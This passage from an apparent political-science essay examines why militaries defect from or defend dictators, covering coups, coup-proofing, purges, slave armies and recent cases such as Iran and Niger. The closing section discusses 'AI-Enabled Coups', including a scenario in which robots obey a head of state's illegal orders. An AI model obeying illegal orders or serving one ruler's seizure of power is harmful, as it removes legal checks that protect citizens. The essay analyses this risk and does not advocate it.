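Tunisia and Egypt fit Bellin's argument. Ben Ali relied on the police for internal security and had not filled the army with men from his own region or family, so the officers had little to lose from his departure and few crimes to answer for. Egypt's generals had a great deal to lose, including a large network of businesses, but the army owned these, not Hosni Mubarak's family, so the generals could expect to keep them under another president.

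The armies of Syria and Bahrain both attacked the protesters. Officers in both countries could expect a new government to treat them as enemies. In Syria, the Assad family had given sensitive military posts to relatives, people from its home region and fellow Alawites, a religious minority, while the protesters came mainly from the Sunni majority. In Bahrain, the Sunni royal family had recruited Sunnis from abroad into the armed forces, and most protesters were Shia. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to help Bahrain's rulers.

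Conscription explains less about whether an army will put down an uprising. Egypt and Tunisia had conscript armies, but so did Syria, where Bashar al-Assad sent in selected units and many ordinary soldiers deserted later. The desertions helped turn the uprising into a civil war, but Assad stayed in power until December 2024, when rebels advanced on Damascus and most of the army stopped fighting within two weeks. The ties that had kept senior officers loyal in 2011 did not make badly paid soldiers fight for him in 2024.

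The four cases fit the theory well, perhaps because they helped inspire it. The 40 uprisings offer a broader check:

- Where rulers had chosen military leaders for their ethnic, regional or similar ties, the army used force in 11 of 17 uprisings. Elsewhere it did so in 8 of 23.
- Armies with a troubling human-rights record used force in 14 of 25 uprisings, and the others in 5 of 15. Officers who have tortured or killed people have more to fear from a new government.
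- The make-up of the crowd made little difference. The protest movement was broad and socially close to the army in 19 of the 21 cases where the army defected, but also in 15 of the 19 where it used force.
- Armies used force in 9 of 12 uprisings against military regimes, 5 of 14 against party regimes and only 3 of 12 against personalist ones.

If the regular army is outside a personal ruler's circle, as Tunisia's was, the last result can be reconciled with Geddes's argument that the circle stays loyal to him until the end. All these groups are small, though, so reclassifying a few cases would weaken any of the differences between them.

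### When generals remove the ruler to save themselves

Officers who don't want to shoot protesters or let them win can remove the ruler themselves. When they do this during an uprising to protect their own positions, it is called an endgame coup. Egypt's military council took over from Mubarak in February 2011 after weeks of protest, and kept control of the state and the transition that followed.

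Between 1945 and 2014, dictatorships faced 77 uprisings that were large, sustained and broad enough to threaten them. To qualify, a protest generally had to involve at least 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population and last a week, unless violence or a resignation ended it sooner. Officers attempted coups in 22 of these uprisings and succeeded every time. Senior officers led 18 of them. In general, junior officers lead most coup attempts, and about half fail.

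Endgame coups remove rulers who have been in office for nearly ten years on average, about twice as long as those removed by other coups. Such rulers have had time to make plotting difficult, but an uprising makes plotting much easier for senior officers. They meet constantly to manage the crisis, so their conversations arouse less suspicion. They also know more than junior officers about the mood in the ranks and the views of foreign governments, and they can tell the ruler in person that nobody will defend him.

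Burkina Faso was one of the four exceptions. In 2014 Isaac Zida, the deputy commander of the presidential guard, pushed aside the army's leadership and took power as President Blaise Compaoré fell. Lower-ranking soldiers, including members of the guard, had mutinied in 2011, which gave them some practice at acting together.

The 100 percent success rate probably exaggerates how safe these coups are, because the data leave out generals who sounded out their colleagues and gave up the plan.

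The protesters usually want more than a new president, so the conflict often continues. Serious unrest followed 24 percent of endgame coups, compared with 12 percent of other successful coups. Endgame coups are so few that the 24 percent amounts to about five countries. Political freedom declined markedly after 41 percent of endgame coups and 34 percent of the others. Adjusted for income, regime type and earlier unrest, the risk of renewed unrest was six times as high after endgame coups as after other coups. The risk of a loss of freedom was two and a half times as high, though that result is only marginally significant.

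Sudan followed this pattern. Its generals removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of protest and agreed to share power with civilians, but they dissolved the joint council in 2021. In Egypt, the army allowed an election and then overthrew the winner, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. If an army only refuses to shoot and no general has yet taken power, politicians and protesters have a chance to negotiate over who will govern.

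### Whether protest or the split comes first

Refusals and endgame coups seem to reverse the order that O'Donnell and Schmitter proposed, in which insiders divide first and the public then responds. If elite divisions invite protest, open quarrels should come before the crowds, and defectors should already have fallen out with the ruler. If protest divides the elite, the quarrels should come after the crowds, and insiders who had shown no earlier disagreement should start to leave. If an economic crisis causes both, either could come first, and the link between divisions and protest should weaken once researchers control for the crisis.

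The fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 had elements of both sequences. Protesters came out after he tried to steal an election. The defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, whose allies among the officers had been plotting a coup, then broke with Marcos, as did a senior general, Fidel Ramos. The Catholic Church called people into the streets to protect the two men, and troops sent against them would not fire through the crowd. The plot began before the final protests, but Marcos's forces could probably have crushed it if the crowd had not been there.

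Evidence about refusals cannot show whether elite splits generally come before mass protest or after it, because soldiers can only refuse to put down an uprising that has already begun. Coup attempts are more useful evidence because they also happen in years without mass protest. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) found that for several decades after 1945, coup attempts were more likely during mass protest campaigns and in the two years after them. This is what one would expect if protest divides elites. But weak regimes may be more prone to both protests and coup attempts, and yearly data cannot detect private disputes among elites that began before the protests.

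Dahl and colleagues cite research finding that nonviolent campaigns often began under unfavourable conditions, which counts against the idea that protesters simply pick weak regimes. On balance, protest seems to produce defections that would otherwise have come later or not at all. It is much harder to tell whether protest creates the disagreements among insiders or forces them to act on disagreements they already had.

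### A weaker link since 2010

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) drew attention to defections during protests. It compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones were almost twice as likely as violent ones to achieve their goals. Nonviolent movements attract more people from more parts of society, and soldiers have less reason to shoot at people who are not shooting at them. Campaigns also succeeded more often when members of the security forces defected, though part of this link may exist because soldiers desert rulers who are already losing.

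Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since the period these findings cover. Chenoweth later reported that their success rate fell from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010.

Dahl and colleagues tested whether the change was more than chance. They used data on non-democracies from 1900 to 2019 and on campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants, and allowed the effect of protest to vary over time. Their model of democratization also adjusted for income, population and the length of authoritarian rule. The periods in which protest had a statistically detectable link with each outcome were quite different:

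- Rulers were more likely to lose office for most of the twentieth century, until around 2010.
- Coup attempts were more likely from 1945 until the mid-1990s, although the link weakened from the 1960s onwards.
- Transitions to democracy were more likely from the early 1980s until around 2014, with a peak just before 2000.

Letting the effect of protest change over time improved the democratization model's fit by about 17 points on a standard measure. Doing the same for any other variable improved it by no more than about 5. In simulations, about ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 would have had to succeed for the decline in democratization to largely disappear.

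That robustness check covers transitions to democracy, not the removal of rulers. A modest effect could also have gone undetected, especially over a period as short as 2010 to 2019. Protests have helped bring down rulers since then. In Bangladesh in August 2024, army commanders decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India.

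Dahl and colleagues suggest that rulers have become better at holding their coalitions together, by monitoring potential challengers more closely and rewarding loyalty more effectively. They call this plausible but do not test it, partly because the available data on disloyal security forces end in 2013.

The 40 uprisings only partly support this claim. Armies refused to put down 14 of the 32 that began before 2010, but only one of the eight that began between 2010 and 2014. Yet six of those eight rulers still fell within a year, about the same rate as before. If rulers have become safer, it may be because fewer protests grow large enough that the ruler has to call in the army. The change could also have come after 2014.

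The timing also counts against the loyalty explanation. Protest stopped being associated with coup attempts in the mid-1990s, just as it was becoming most effective at producing democracy. A steady increase in elite loyalty would not explain both. After the Cold War, officers may have avoided coups because foreign governments punished coups more severely, while other insiders may have presented themselves as reformers because elections had become a safer way out.

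More violence is not an obvious explanation either. In dictatorships with protest campaigns, average physical repression fell from 0.54 in the 1990s to 0.45 in the 2010s on a scale from 0 to 1, although this measures repression in whole countries, not the treatment of particular protests. Dahl and colleagues give more weight to foreign patrons. Washington's withdrawal of support from Marcos encouraged his allies to leave him. Since then, Western governments have often preferred stability to elections in the Middle East, and rulers under pressure have been able to turn to China. Insiders who expect a patron to keep the ruler in power have less reason to desert him, so part of what looks like loyalty may depend on foreign governments' decisions.

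### Iran in 2026

Iran's rulers faced a mass uprising and the violent death of their leader within about two months. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and turned into calls for political change. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, then called for demonstrations on 8 January. Unprecedented crowds marched in cities nationwide, and the authorities shut down the internet that night.

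That day and the next were the deadliest of the crackdown, according to a speech to the Human Rights Council by Sara Hossain, chair of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The government has published the names of 3,038 people killed, but the mission believes the true number may be significantly higher. Security forces killed people in all 31 provinces, according to the mission's findings in Radio Farda's Persian-language report *کمیته حقیقت‌یاب سازمان ملل*. The mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to the headline of The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

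Enough people in every part of the country therefore obeyed orders to shoot. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, an analysis written during the crackdown by the British defence institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defections and little evidence that the authorities had needed their elite units. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, Iran normally sends the police's special units and the Basij, a militia under the Revolutionary Guards, against protesters.

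Anonymous Iranian officials told *The Telegraph* that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, stayed in closer contact with the Guards than with the army or the police because he thought the Guards almost certain not to defect. FDD's Long War Journal (2026), published by a Washington think tank that is hawkish on Iran, relays the claim. If the claim is true, Khamenei saw a real possibility that the army or the police would refuse orders.

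In *What's Keeping the Iranian Regime in Power—for Now* (Miller, Sadjadpour and Wright 2026), a conversation published that month, Karim Sadjadpour argues that the regime had already purged the insiders most likely to break away. Many of the Shah's officials had studied in the West and could start again there, while officials of the Islamic Republic have few places to go. Robin Wright adds that many young conscripts serve in the Guards for practical reasons such as shorter hours and do not necessarily share their leaders' ideology. But a soldier who refuses orders alone loses his job in a terrible economy. The communications blackout probably made it harder for unhappy soldiers to learn whether others felt the same.

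On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, and President Trump called on the Guards to lay down their weapons. Asadzade (2026) wrote in March, in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, that there were still no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership. He attributes this partly to institutions that spread power among the Guards, clergy, judiciary and other bodies, so the system did not depend on one man. The war also made some of the government's critics more afraid of foreign occupation or partition than of the regime. It is therefore impossible to know how the security forces would have behaved if Khamenei had died in peacetime, with crowds still in the streets.

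Open conflict among insiders came later. By July, conservatives were divided between pragmatists who wanted a deal with Washington and hardliners who opposed concessions, according to ynet's *Conservatives vs. conservatives* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*. Hilotin's *Iran’s fractious power struggle* describes hardliners accusing "compromisers" of betrayal over the ceasefire. "Hardliner" here refers to foreign policy, so the pragmatists are softliners in O'Donnell and Schmitter's sense only if they also favour some political opening at home. The Middle East Institute sees the division as narrower than it looks, mostly about how much to compromise and how quickly.

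As of early December, the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had still not appeared in public, but Azizi thinks hardliners close to him are gaining influence. In August Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards during the 1980s war with Iraq, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. On 30 November Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. Repression has also continued, and UN Geneva records at least 29 protest-related executions between March and the end of August.

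Iran fits the pattern that Dahl and colleagues found after 2010, since an enormous uprising produced no visible split at the top. Iran's elite is split over what to concede to the United States, but that has not so far threatened the regime. The security forces may be less united than they look, because outsiders might never hear of a unit that quietly refused to shoot in January. But neither faction has an obvious reason to encourage disobedience, because both would depend on the same forces if the protests returned.

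## How rulers have tried to prevent defection

The clerics who took power in Iran in 1979 did not trust the army they inherited from the Shah, so they kept it but built a second one, the Revolutionary Guards, beside it. That is why Iran's leaders could rely on the Guards in January. Building a second army is a form of coup-proofing, the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup (Quinlivan 1999, *Coup-Proofing*).

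Most coup-proofing manages the insiders a ruler already has. He can set them against one another, dismiss the dangerous ones, or give them a reason to wait. Some rulers went further and replaced their insiders with people who had no family, land or followers in the country, hoping that such people would have nobody else to serve. (Handing the work to AI would take this second approach to its limit.)

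### Rival armies

Quinlivan studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers had stayed in power through wars and internal crises. Syria had three successful coups in 1949, but no coup succeeded there after Hafez al-Asad's in 1970. All three regimes practised counterbalancing, which means keeping rival armed forces that can check one another. Each paid for a second army that answered to the ruler through its own chain of command. This army needed enough heavy weapons, close enough to the palace, to fight whatever units plotters could bring into the capital, but it did not have to be able to win a civil war.

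Rulers prefer to staff the forces that protect them with relatives or members of their own tribe or sect, but these groups are seldom large enough. Alawites made up about 12 percent of Syrians. Even if every Alawite man between 20 and 49 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had about 18 security personnel per 1,000 people, slightly below the 20 that a government may need during an internal conflict. Saddam Hussein's tribe had some 20,000 people, about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. Quinlivan calculates that filling the lower ranks of one division takes a community of more than 70,000, even if every man between 20 and 39 serves.

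Rulers have their own people guard the regime and put everyone else in the regular army. But the guard can grow too large for the ruler's own people to fill. During the war with Iran, Iraq's Republican Guard expanded from one brigade to 28 and had to recruit from many backgrounds. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

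Iraq also stopped relying on a single security service after its chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government in June 1973. Saddam's regime then created several agencies that watched the army and one another. Oddly, all three countries also trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that a skilled officer who expects to fight the guard will want overwhelming force, so he must recruit more units, and each one raises the risk that somebody informs on the plot.

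In Syria, a force meant to prevent coups nearly carried one out. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, which had four brigades and were the largest force in Damascus. After Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Asad stayed in power because he had other forces to use against the Defence Companies. He brought in the special forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard, and the two sides faced each other for about a month in early 1984, until Rifaat backed down at a meeting with his brother. Asad then sent him abroad and cut the Defence Companies to the size and pay of an ordinary division.

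Counterbalancing weakens a country's defences. When Syria attacked Israel in 1973, it held back its new T-62 tanks with the Republican Guard and two reserve divisions, so the troops who made the surprise first assault had older equipment. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that led its offensive. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) also argues that coup-proofing harms an army's performance in battle.

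Coup-proofing may also encourage rebellion. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argues that it contributes most to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because the ruler hesitates to send guard units, which often fight well, from the palace to the provinces.

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases show how coup-proofing can work but not how often it succeeds. Coup-proofing also does not protect a regime from every threat, as the American invasion that removed Saddam in 2003 showed.

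### Whether rival forces prevent coups

Statistical studies of counterbalancing disagree, sometimes directly. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines data on security forces across countries with sixteen case studies. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster 2015) uses data from 1975 to 1999 to examine how evenly rulers had divided their armed forces. *Coup-proofing* (Jin) reports two results from a 2012 study by Powell, which found different results for different types of force.

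| Study | Fewer attempts? | Attempts less likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | No, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt the next year | Yes |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Yes, up to about two equally strong forces, after which the risk may rise again | No robust effect |
| Powell's 2012 study, number of ground combat forces | No | No |
| Powell's 2012 study, paramilitary forces | Yes | Yes |

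Studies must disagree partly because they define rival forces differently, since a presidential guard, a militia and a second army pose different problems for plotters. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best defence depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers. A study that groups all plotters together could miss an effect that applies to only one group.

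De Bruin finds that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, rather than by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. This makes sense if a coup succeeds when officers believe that everyone else has joined it. A guard that expects to lose its privileges under a new ruler may keep fighting after the plotters have announced victory on the radio.

But the same privileges can provoke the army. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard regiment with better conditions than the regular army's. The army overthrew him in 1966, and officers who took part later complained about the guard. A ruler is least safe while he is still building the new force, because the army already has a grievance and the guard can't yet protect him. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats the timing of counterbalancing as essential to its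 success.

Even successful coup-proofing may only delay a ruler's fall. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing ended the region's rapid series of coups without making officers much less inclined to attempt them. A small yearly risk adds up over a long reign. A ruler with a 3 percent chance of falling to a coup each year has a better than even chance of falling to one within 25 years.

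### Purging while it is safe

Purging a strong rival is risky even when a ruler most fears a coup, because a rival who sees the purge coming can strike first. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 while the general was out of the country, and the army took over within 17 hours.

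Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses a two-period model to argue that rulers purge when insiders are temporarily weak. Suppose a coup by insiders would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding this year and, without a purge, a 50 percent chance next year. A purge started now takes effect next year. Insiders accept it if it leaves them at least a 20 percent chance, because they gain nothing by striking early, but they strike at once if it would leave them less. The ruler therefore purges until next year's chance is exactly 20 percent.

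The purge also reduces what the ruler has to offer the insiders. Suppose the regime has 100 to share and fighting would destroy 10, so a successful coup would give the insiders 90. If a purge keeps their chance of success next year at 20 percent instead of 50, the ruler has to offer them 18 instead of 45, so the purge is worthwhile if he loses less than 27 by carrying it out. If their chance is instead 50 percent this year and 20 percent next year, the insiders attack now whatever he does.

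Sudduth suggests that insiders are especially weak just after a successful coup. The coup has shown how many armed men support the new ruler, so few officers expect enough help for another attempt. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, tried to overthrow him, but other officers refused to join, and the plotters were soon arrested and executed.

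She tested the argument on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify political purges of officers and security chiefs. Purges took place in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule. In their first couple of years, dictators who had taken power in a coup faced a lower coup risk than other dictators, and in roughly their first five they were more likely to purge. More generally, purges were more likely, and the victims of higher rank, when a ruler's coup risk fell below the usual level for his country. Her dissertation, Koga (2013), *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that failed coups open a similar opportunity, which fits Timoneda's finding that rulers gather power quickly after surviving one.

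The coup risk used in these tests is itself an estimate. New rulers may also purge early because seizing power takes more allies than keeping it, and selectorate theory implies that they would drop the extra ones. Sudduth's figures on coup risk support her explanation, but both explanations could be true.

A purge can badly weaken an army. Stalin's purges of 1937 and 1938 removed tens of thousands of Soviet officers and killed three of the five marshals. The army then fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939, partly because the surviving officers had learned that initiative was dangerous and partly because rapid expansion had left it short of trained officers. Any ruler who promotes people for loyalty instead of ability runs a similar risk.

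Purges may not make the ruler safer. In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) studied 114 countries under authoritarian rule between 1950 and 2004. They expected violence against insiders to increase the risk of a coup, because people who think they may be next have little to lose by plotting. In their data, more purges did go with more coups.

Bove and Rivera's measure is crude, since it counts jailings and executions of the regime's outside opponents as well as of insiders. Purges were significantly linked to coups two and three years later, but the link to coups the following year fell just short of significance. One possible explanation, based on Sudduth's argument, is that rulers purge when insiders are unusually weak. The risk of a coup would then tend to rise as the insiders recover, even if the purge left them weaker than they would otherwise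 have been. Much of Sudduth's data also consists of dismissals, while Bove and Rivera's includes executions, and an officer who expects to be executed has more reason to risk his life in a coup than one who expects to retire quietly.

### Legislatures and named successors

Bove and Rivera expected elected legislatures to have the opposite effect, and they found that the risk of a successful coup was almost seven times higher in autocracies without one. They argue that a legislature gives powerful people a place to bargain over policy, gives softliners hope of slow reform without a coup, and lets the ruler see who is unhappy.

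Data on legislatures also helped the model distinguish coup years from years without coups. Given one of each at random, the model assigned the higher risk to the coup year about 85 percent of the time. That fell to 78 percent without the data on legislatures, but only to 83 percent without the data on protests and strikes.

These findings do not prove that a legislature makes a ruler safe. Secure rulers may be more willing to hold elections, and officers who seize power often close parliament and then face coups themselves. Bove and Rivera got similar results when they used the legislature's status up to three years earlier, which makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out. They also found that 18 percent of the coups occurred under an elected legislature and without a purge, as in Thailand in 1957 and El Salvador in 1961.

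The benefit of parties and legislatures probably depends on who is plotting. *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* summarizes Sudduth's work with Kim, which found that these institutions reduce reshuffling coups but have almost no effect on regime-change coups. Members of the ruling coalition can use a legislature to restrain the ruler, but officers shut out of the coalition can't, and their exclusion may make them angrier. Reshuffling coups account for fewer than 38 percent of attempts, so legislatures do little to prevent most of them. Even when legislatures work, they carry a risk for the ruler, because insiders who can bargain with him there can also find out who agrees with them.

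Rulers can also discourage defection by setting rules for succession. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein 2017) finds that such rules protect dictators from coup attempts. Insiders who stand to gain from an orderly succession have less reason to seize power early, and a plot is harder to organize without them.

A designated successor may overthrow the ruler himself. Tunisia's constitution made the prime minister next in line for the presidency, and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had been prime minister for about five weeks when he removed President Habib Bourguiba in 1987. Sharman argues in a working paper that autocrats know this risk and name successors only once the threat of a coup is already low. If so, succession rules may reflect a ruler's security more than they create it. The most useful evidence would come from rulers who adopted such a rule while they were still in danger of a coup.

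### Soldiers with no home but the barracks

All these measures leave the ruler dependent on generals, party leaders or relatives with followers of their own. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled a large Islamic empire from Iraq, tried to escape this dependence by buying their soldiers. Al-Mutasim, caliph from 833 to 842, built an army of Turks from Central Asia, many of them slaves. They had no relatives at court and no stake in Baghdad's rivalries. The city's people disliked them so much that al-Mutasim moved with them to a new capital at Samarra.

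The Turkish troops served the caliph al-Mutasim well. Under his son al-Mutawakkil, their commanders were rich and lived around the palace. Al-Mutawakkil tried to reduce their power by recruiting other troops and taking back some of their estates. In 861 a group of Turks murdered him, probably with his eldest son's knowledge. Turkish commanders installed four caliphs over the next nine years, and three died violently. One of the three, al-Mutazz, lost the throne when he could not pay the troops.

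But the soldiers kept the dynasty, replacing one Abbasid with another, because they needed a caliph to make their pay and appointments legitimate. The murders stopped for a time after 870, when al-Muwaffaq, a brother of the new caliph, took command of the army and led it in a long war in southern Iraq.

In Egypt, slave soldiers known as mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned", also took over the state. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea in the 1240s, because other troops had deserted him during his struggle for the throne. He died in 1249 while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His mamluks helped defeat the crusade, but his heir, Turanshah, began giving the best posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed Turanshah in May 1250, and one of their commanders soon became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of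 1517, buying new boys in each generation to fill their ranks. In the terms used for modern coups, their takeover was a change of regime, whereas the guards at Samarra had reshuffled the leadership.

A palace guard recruited from the ruler's own people can also become a kingmaker. The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, consisted mostly of Italians. Under Tiberius, its commander Sejanus gathered it into one camp at the edge of Rome, while the legions were far away on the frontiers. In the year 41 some of its officers murdered Caligula. Guardsmen then proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he paid each of them a large bonus. In 193 the guard killed Pertinax less than three months into his reign and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. Septimius Severus then marched on Rome with the Danube legions, dismissed the guard and replaced it with his own soldiers.

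The Ottoman sultans were more successful, and for much longer. From the late fourteenth century they took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as officials or as infantry called janissaries. A slave official could gain great power and lose it suddenly. Suleiman the Magnificent made his slave and friend Ibrahim grand vizier in 1523 and had him strangled in 1536. The state took Ibrahim's fortune, and no faction rebelled to avenge him.

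The janissaries were harder to control, because there were thousands of them and they lived together. They helped force Bayezid II off the throne in 1512. Over the following century they also married, took up trades in Istanbul and enrolled their sons in the corps. They overthrew and killed Osman II in 1622 when they suspected him of planning a new army to replace them. In 1807 they and other troops deposed Selim III, who had built such an army.

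### Reigns in Europe and the Islamic world

Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney argue that this way of recruiting soldiers had consequences for centuries. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), they compared how long rulers reigned in western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but afterwards they grew longer in western Europe without a similar increase in the Islamic world. In an extreme example, Egypt had more than forty sultans between 1250 and 1517, while England had thirteen kings.

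Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings had too little tax revenue to pay a standing army, so they gave land to lords in return for military service. The lords became strong enough to resist them, which forced kings to bargain, first with individual lords and later with assemblies. Because a king couldn't seize his lords' property at will, they had less reason to overthrow him, and the throne was less worth taking. Muslim rulers who could buy soldiers abroad had less need to bargain with local landowners, who never gained the same power to restrain them. These rulers were freer from local elites but vulnerable to their own armies.

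This is close to the modern argument that allies who can credibly threaten a ruler make him keep his promises. It also implies that a ruler who gets rid of such allies may shorten his reign.

The comparison is limited because the two regions differed in many ways besides recruitment, including their exposure to invasions from the steppe. Succession is probably the most serious rival explanation. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer lost their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Most Islamic dynasties had no such fixed rule, and a ruler might leave many sons by different mothers. A rule that favours sons over brothers also tends to produce younger kings, who would reign longer even if nobody ever overthrew a king.

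Byzantium also complicates the argument, because its Christian emperors did not depend on slave soldiers in this way, yet rivals repeatedly overthrew them. That fits the idea that feudal bargaining protected kings in the West, but it suggests that rulers could be just as insecure without mamluks. Regimes could also last when individual reigns were short. The mamluk system lasted for more than 250 years even though individual sultans fell quickly, and the Ottoman dynasty survived for six centuries even though its soldiers repeatedly deposed sultans.

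### When the replacements gained leverage

A lack of local ties kept individuals dependent on the ruler, but not whole regiments. Suleiman could kill Ibrahim because every other official still obeyed Suleiman and many wanted Ibrahim's job. Several thousand soldiers who have trained together since boyhood can rely on one another, and they don't need followers in the country if they already hold the palace.

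Many of the killings came when a ruler tried to replace a force that had itself been brought in to replace an earlier one. Al-Mutawakkil, Turanshah, Osman and Selim all threatened the position of a force that was still at full strength, a mistake according to Sudduth's model. The rulers who succeeded had another army ready first. Severus brought his legions with him. Mahmud II, who became Ottoman sultan in 1808, waited 18 years and won over the artillery and the religious leaders before he shelled the janissaries' barracks in 1826 and abolished the corps.

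Early in his reign, Mahmud also had the unusual advantage of being the dynasty's only surviving man. He had ordered his brother's death, so the janissaries had no other Ottoman to put in his place. Soldiers who can't rule in their own name depend on having a candidate for the throne. The mamluks of Cairo avoided this limit by taking the throne themselves.

Pay and personal loyalty also mattered. Al-Mutasim and al-Salih Ayyub had bought and promoted their own men, and both died in office. Rulers ran into trouble when they inherited soldiers who owed them nothing or ran out of money. A ruler was safest if he personally commanded and paid his guards, kept a second force that could beat them, and left them no obvious candidate to install in his place.

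Niger's military government has lately had to rely on outsiders for protection. Its leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), by the coup researcher Salah Ben Hammou, describes how officers with personal ties to Tchiani have since taken politically sensitive posts. Meanwhile, soldiers at the front have suffered heavy losses fighting jihadist groups. In 2025 the garrison at Termit mutinied over living conditions and supply shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

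The larger revolt began around midnight on 28 August 2026 and lasted through the 29th. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), soldiers seized the airport air base in the capital, Niamey, took other soldiers hostage and fought near the presidential palace. They outnumbered the presidential guard the junta sent against them. Analysts said the mutineers held the base for several hours, until Russia's Africa Corps intervened on the ground and from the air. The corps is believed to have only 200 to 300 people in Niger.

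The Russian ambassador gave the corps much of the credit and said Niger had asked for the help. Russia has an interest in making its soldiers look indispensable, and the corps may also have been protecting itself, since its Niger headquarters is at the same airport. Still, a few hundred foreigners appear to have helped decide a fight that the ruler's own guard was struggling to win.

The Africa Corps meets some of the conditions that kept earlier guards dependent. Its men have no following in Niger, and no Russian officer could plausibly become president. But Tchiani did not recruit them and can't promote or dismiss them, because they answer to Moscow. He also has few other protectors, since the junta sent away the French and American troops who were there before the coup. If Russia wants mining rights, a larger base or a say in appointments, he will find it harder to refuse than he would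 have in July.

The Russians could bring Tchiani down just by staying in their barracks during the next mutiny. Russia kept Bashar al-Assad in power with air strikes from 2015, but did little to stop the rebels who reached Damascus in 2024, and then gave him asylum. A Nigerien officer planning a coup therefore has good reason to find out what the Russians at the airport would do, and perhaps to offer them better terms.

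## Whether AI could remove a ruler's need for insiders

A plotter in Niamey could offer the Russians at the airport better terms, but he could not bribe or frighten a machine that obeyed only the president. Some writers on AI therefore think that future rulers might get what the caliphs and sultans wanted when they bought their soldiers, a workforce with nobody else to serve. The argument has four premises:

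1. Rulers fall because people they need can withdraw their help.
2. AI could do those people's work.
3. The AI would obey the ruler alone.
4. The ruler could complete the change before the insiders act.

If all four are true, a ruler could make himself safe from defection. We assume for now that the third is true, although hidden loyalties, foreign suppliers or disobedient AI could each make it false.

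Insiders are a major threat to dictators, and removed about 45 of every 100 who left office in Svolik's data. But rulers also die, lose elections and lose wars, and replacing his officials with AI would not have protected Saddam Hussein from the American invasion. A ruler who no longer needed insiders might also end his own regime while keeping his office. Geddes and colleagues date a new regime in Cameroon from the year Paul Biya discarded the coalition he had inherited. By the same rule, a ruler who replaced his whole leadership group with AI would have started a new regime.

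### Where the argument comes from

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make the fullest case that AI could remove a ruler's need for insiders. Even dictators rely on other people, whose loyalty they have to earn and keep, but an AI workforce could be "singularly loyal" to one leader. Davidson and his coauthors don't expect this to happen by default, because many people will want government AI to follow the law, but it could still happen through haste and confusion. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

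They are mainly concerned with people who seize power, including in democracies. But they also consider that afterwards the new ruler could replace everyone who helped him, including his closest allies.

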